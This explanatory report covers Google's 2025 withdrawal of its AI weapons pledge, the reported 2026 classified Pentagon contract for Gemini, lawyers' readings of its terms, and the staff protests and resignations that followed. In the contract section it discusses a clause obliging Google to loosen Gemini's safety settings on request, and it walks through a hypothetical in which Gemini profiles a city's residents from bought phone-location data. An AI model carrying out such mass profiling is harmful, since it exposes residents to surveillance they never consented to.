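The best-known supporter was Andrew Ng, who had founded and led the AI research group Google Brain. "I'm very glad that Google has changed its stance," he said at a conference for military veterans who start companies, according to TechCrunch's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*.

DeepLearning.AI's newsletter made the fuller argument, though it isn't independent of Ng, who also founded that company. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* argued that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that their citizens have a responsibility to support those who risk their lives for them. It said that defence contractors such as Anduril and Palantir had taken on military work while Google stayed away, and that refusing to engage with military AI "doesn't make the risks go away". Defence investors had held a similar view for years. Tiku and De Vynck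 wrote that people in Silicon Valley's growing defence industry often described the staff revolt over Project Maven as a turning point.

This argument is stronger against critics who want Google to do no military work than against those who accept some military work but want fixed limits on it. A company can help defend a democracy and still refuse, for example, to build weapons that fire without human approval.

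### Hassabis's assurance that nothing had changed

Hassabis went further in an interview with TIME that April, saying that "nothing's changed about our principles". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) reminded him that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 it had agreed not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he had not, and that Google had "updated things" because the world had become more dangerous. He said the requirement that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm had always been fundamental, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

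Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, disputed this assurance in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). In a heading, he paraphrased it as a claim that the principles "haven't changed". Below the heading, he quoted the first part of the TIME answer but left out what Hassabis said next about widely available models. Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the new principles, which no longer contained the bans on weapons and surveillance, so Turner thought Hassabis could not also claim that nothing had changed.

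The two texts mostly support Turner. Hassabis was right that the balancing test dates from 2018 and that the new document still refers to international law and human rights. But three of the four exclusions had no balancing test, and Google deleted them, so what he told TIME about the content of the principles was wrong. His earlier remark to Axios, that "our values and our intent has not changed", is easier to defend because it concerns what Google's leaders believe, which nobody can check against a document.

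Turner also argued that a balancing test is not a principle, because a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later when the benefits look attractive. This is slightly too strict, since requiring benefits to *substantially* outweigh risks does exclude projects whose benefits are only a little greater. But the people who want a project also estimate its benefits and risks, so such a rule restrains them much less than a ban would.

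Google has not restored the pledge. Its web page, *Our AI Principles*, still had the same three principles in August 2026. That month, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported Hassabis's departure as chief executive. ConductAtlas recorded the 2025 wording on bold innovation as still in force that October.

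## The 2026 Pentagon contract and the staff protests

In 2025, the year Google dropped its 2018 pledge, it was one of several AI companies that signed Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Google had already won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, while the pledge was still in force.

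The Pentagon then adopted Gemini in steps, according to The Next Web. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a service built on Google's chatbot. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of three million, but only on unclassified systems. Finally, a contract amendment opened Gemini to classified networks, which the military uses for work such as planning missions and choosing targets. Google and the Pentagon signed it at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

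### The pressure from Anthropic's exclusion

Anthropic's Pentagon contract ruled out using its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use", according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner's account of a campaign inside Google against such a deal. In late February, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to drop the restrictions.

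Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Until then, only foreign companies had received that label, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The designation also threatened Anthropic's income from outside the military, because Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. He later backed down. Google had reason to worry about similar treatment, since it holds many government contracts and was facing antitrust cases. Turner listed both pressures in a memo that correctly predicted Google would give in.

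However, the threat had weakened by the time Google signed. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that a federal judge had called the designation "Orwellian" and blocked its enforcement, though the litigation continued. The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Refusing was costly, but Anthropic, a much smaller company than Google, had done it and stayed in business.

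Google may have first asked for firmer limits. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) cited a report that Google's proposed deal included conditions similar to Anthropic's.

### The reported terms

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the contract. Most of what outsiders know comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, but Google and Pentagon officials have since confirmed parts of it.

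| Reported term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Google amends an existing contract and provides access through a programming interface (API) | Google confirmed it |
| The Pentagon may use the AI for "any lawful government purpose" | Leak; a Pentagon official confirmed that the contract has "lawful use" language |
| The AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons unless people have "appropriate" oversight and control | Leak; Google has said much the same in public as a statement of its own views |
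| Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions | Leak |
| Google must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request | Leak |

Early reports differed on the third term. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described a deal with no exclusions for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but warned that the claim came from a single anonymous source. Other outlets soon quoted the "should not" wording, also from The Information. The dispute then moved from whether the contract mentioned these uses to whether it prohibited them.

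### How lawyers read the wording

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks it prohibits neither. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes him as saying that "should not" differs from "shall not" or "will not", and "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". On his reading, the contract records that the parties don't want such uses, but the Pentagon would not breach it by going ahead. If Bullock is right, the early reports misstated the wording but were roughly right about its effect.

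The phrase "appropriate human oversight" weakens the clause further. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that the phrase need not require human involvement between the choice of a target and the order to fire, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. An officer who sets a weapon's rules in the morning could arguably count as overseeing it for the whole day. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision, because otherwise the operator may simply approve whatever the system recommends.

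The clause on safety settings matters because Gemini might otherwise refuse requests that the contract allows. Bullock reads the clause as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks lawful use by the Pentagon. This could have an innocent purpose, since a bomb disposal unit has little use for a model that refuses to discuss explosives. Google's commercial customers can adjust some filters too, but they must still obey the Prohibited Use Policy, whereas the Pentagon's main limit appears to be the law.

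OpenAI says that it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI also seemed to give a contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. Google's deal has no equivalent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. That evidence is limited for both contracts. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock acknowledged that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

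### Google's defence

Google gave the press a list of uses few people would object to, including logistics, translation for diplomats, fleet maintenance and cybersecurity. It said that providing access to its commercial models under "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. It also said it remained committed to a consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

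On the day of the signing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in a routine internal newsletter that Google supported the consensus on "lawful use of AI", but he did not mention a deal. Employees learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. In a memo to staff the next day, Walker wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days". The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* reported that the company intended to continue. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) noted that Walker neither confirmed the contract directly nor specified which safeguards applied to it.

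Managers also reassured employees that the Pentagon was getting "only API access". With an ordinary API, a customer sends requests to Google's servers, where Google can look for misuse. Turner considered this misleading, because a commander would be unlikely to send classified plans to a company's data centre. He guessed that Google would install Gemini on government servers with no connection to Google's.

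Google's statement mentions access "on Google infrastructure" as one option, so he may be only partly right. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Google has offered Gemini to customers for secret and top-secret work since May 2025, on equipment that includes an appliance cut off from outside networks. Google could not watch for misuse on such equipment as it does on its public service.

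The Pentagon has a more principled argument. It says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but it will not give private companies the final say over lawful operations. In a democracy, there are good reasons to let elected governments and courts decide such questions instead of a supplier's executives. The argument's weakness is that the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible.

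### An example: profiling residents from bought data

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys the location records of every phone in an American city from a data broker, then asks Gemini to work out where each resident lives, works and worships, and who attends protests. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can lawfully buy commercial data and feed it to AI systems, even though the result may amount to mass surveillance.

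The 2018 pledge would have required Google to ask whether its technology was being deployed for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The pledge covered using information as well as collecting it, so it would have applied even though a broker had gathered the records. Complying with US law would not have settled the question, because the pledge relied on international norms. A reviewer could therefore have rejected a system Google was building for this job, but a reviewer who saw only a general contract for Gemini might well have approved it. The pledge also gave Google no way to discover the profiling afterwards.

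The Prohibited Use Policy applies to the request itself. Its ban on tracking or monitoring people "without their consent" fits the case well, because residents who shared their location with a weather app did not agree to let the government profile them. The agency could reply that it was only analysing existing records. Google could reject this argument and suspend an ordinary customer, or it could make an exception.

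It is uncertain whether the Pentagon has to follow that policy on classified networks. Before the deal, Reuters reported that the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to supply their tools on those networks without the standard restrictions on users.

Under the 2026 contract as reported, the agency would probably get its profiles. The purpose is lawful if the experts are right about the law. Profiling a whole city looks like domestic mass surveillance, but the agency could claim that an analyst who checks the results provides appropriate oversight. Even if that claim failed, the agency would have broken no binding term, on Bullock's reading. If Gemini refused the request, the agency could ask Google to change the safety settings, and Google would have to help, perhaps without learning why.

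### The open letter and the union drive

Many employees had tried to prevent a deal like this. In February more than 900 people at Google publicly urged the company to support Anthropic's limits. Turner also organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which about 250 colleagues signed. In March Dean, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, signed a court brief backing Anthropic.

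Turner then wrote a 25-page document proposing contract language and an internal review body that would report each year to Google's AI staff. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner never received an assessment from them.

On 27 April, hours before the signing, employees published an open letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reported more than 560 signatures. The total passed 600 the same day, and the signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). By 4 May, around 1,000 people had signed, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan.

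The signers argued that Google could neither see nor stop harmful uses on classified systems, so the only safe course was to "reject any classified workloads". That would also have excluded harmless classified work, such as defending military networks. Turner signed the letter although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

DeepMind's British staff took a more formal route on 5 May, when they asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted to stop the US military and Israel from using Google's AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

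### The resignations

Turner left because of the contract and published his account in the summer. By then, he knew of only one other person who had left over it: René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security. Collins (2026) reported Mayrhofer's resignation on 12 June in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* described him as a self-declared pacifist and privacy advocate.

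Dean left in early August. Turner welcomed his departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon. The news came on the day Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes delayed models and staff burnout during this period. There is little basis for counting Dean among the protesters.

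Two more DeepMind researchers left in October. Andreas Kirsch, who had said in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there, resigned in early October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, left on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after news of the contract broke, using sick leave and holiday.

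Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus and told colleagues she no longer believed their technology would benefit society overall. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

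The Maven petition had about four times as many signatures as the 2026 letter, although Google was a smaller company then. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, gave Fortune's Beatrice Nolan several explanations for the difference. Layoffs have made technology workers easier to replace, and executives hope that AI will replace some of them. Google also closed its internal social network and many mailing lists after Maven, which made it harder for staff to organise. Some employees did not know about the 2026 letter. Those who did may also have remembered that Google had fired Nimbus protesters.

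Google's competitors also made resistance harder. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms, so Google could tell its employees that the military would get comparable AI anyway. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and lose only one modest contract, but by 2026 Anthropic's treatment suggested that the government might punish a refusal.

Staff still had some influence on the Pentagon. In March, The New York Times reported that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because of Maven, and that the brief supporting Anthropic had added to their concern. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* quotes this report as evidence that the campaign had an effect. Turner had concluded that 100 ordinary resignations would not change Google's position, but that a few researchers it could not easily replace might. He placed most of his hopes in Dean. As far as Turner could tell,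 Dean never threatened to leave over the deal, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked.

### Google's claim that it still reviews such contracts

In October 2026, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI Principles, according to EconoTimes. It added that employees have channels for raising concerns.

The best evidence for this is that Google withdrew from a weapons project in February, a year after deleting its ban on such work. It had been taking part in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology that would turn spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. When Google notified the government on 11 February, it officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records that Bloomberg saw showed that the decision followed an ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported.

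But the drone project had a single purpose that reviewers could assess before Google built anything, and a contract for any lawful purpose gives them much less to assess. Turner asked how Google could weigh benefits against harms when it did not know what the Pentagon would do with Gemini. Google could estimate the likely uses when it signed, but because the network is classified, it may never learn whether its estimate was right.

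The AI Principles also make Google's claim easy to meet, because the 2025 version names no application that Google must refuse. The acceptable use policies are stricter. The Prohibited Use Policy forbids some conduct that may be lawful, such as tracking people without their consent, which is hard to reconcile with permission for any lawful purpose. Google may have waived such rules for the Pentagon, or it may interpret them as allowing lawful government work, but it has not said which. Reviewing a contract against a policy also does not oblige the customer to follow that policy. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for military and classified uses.
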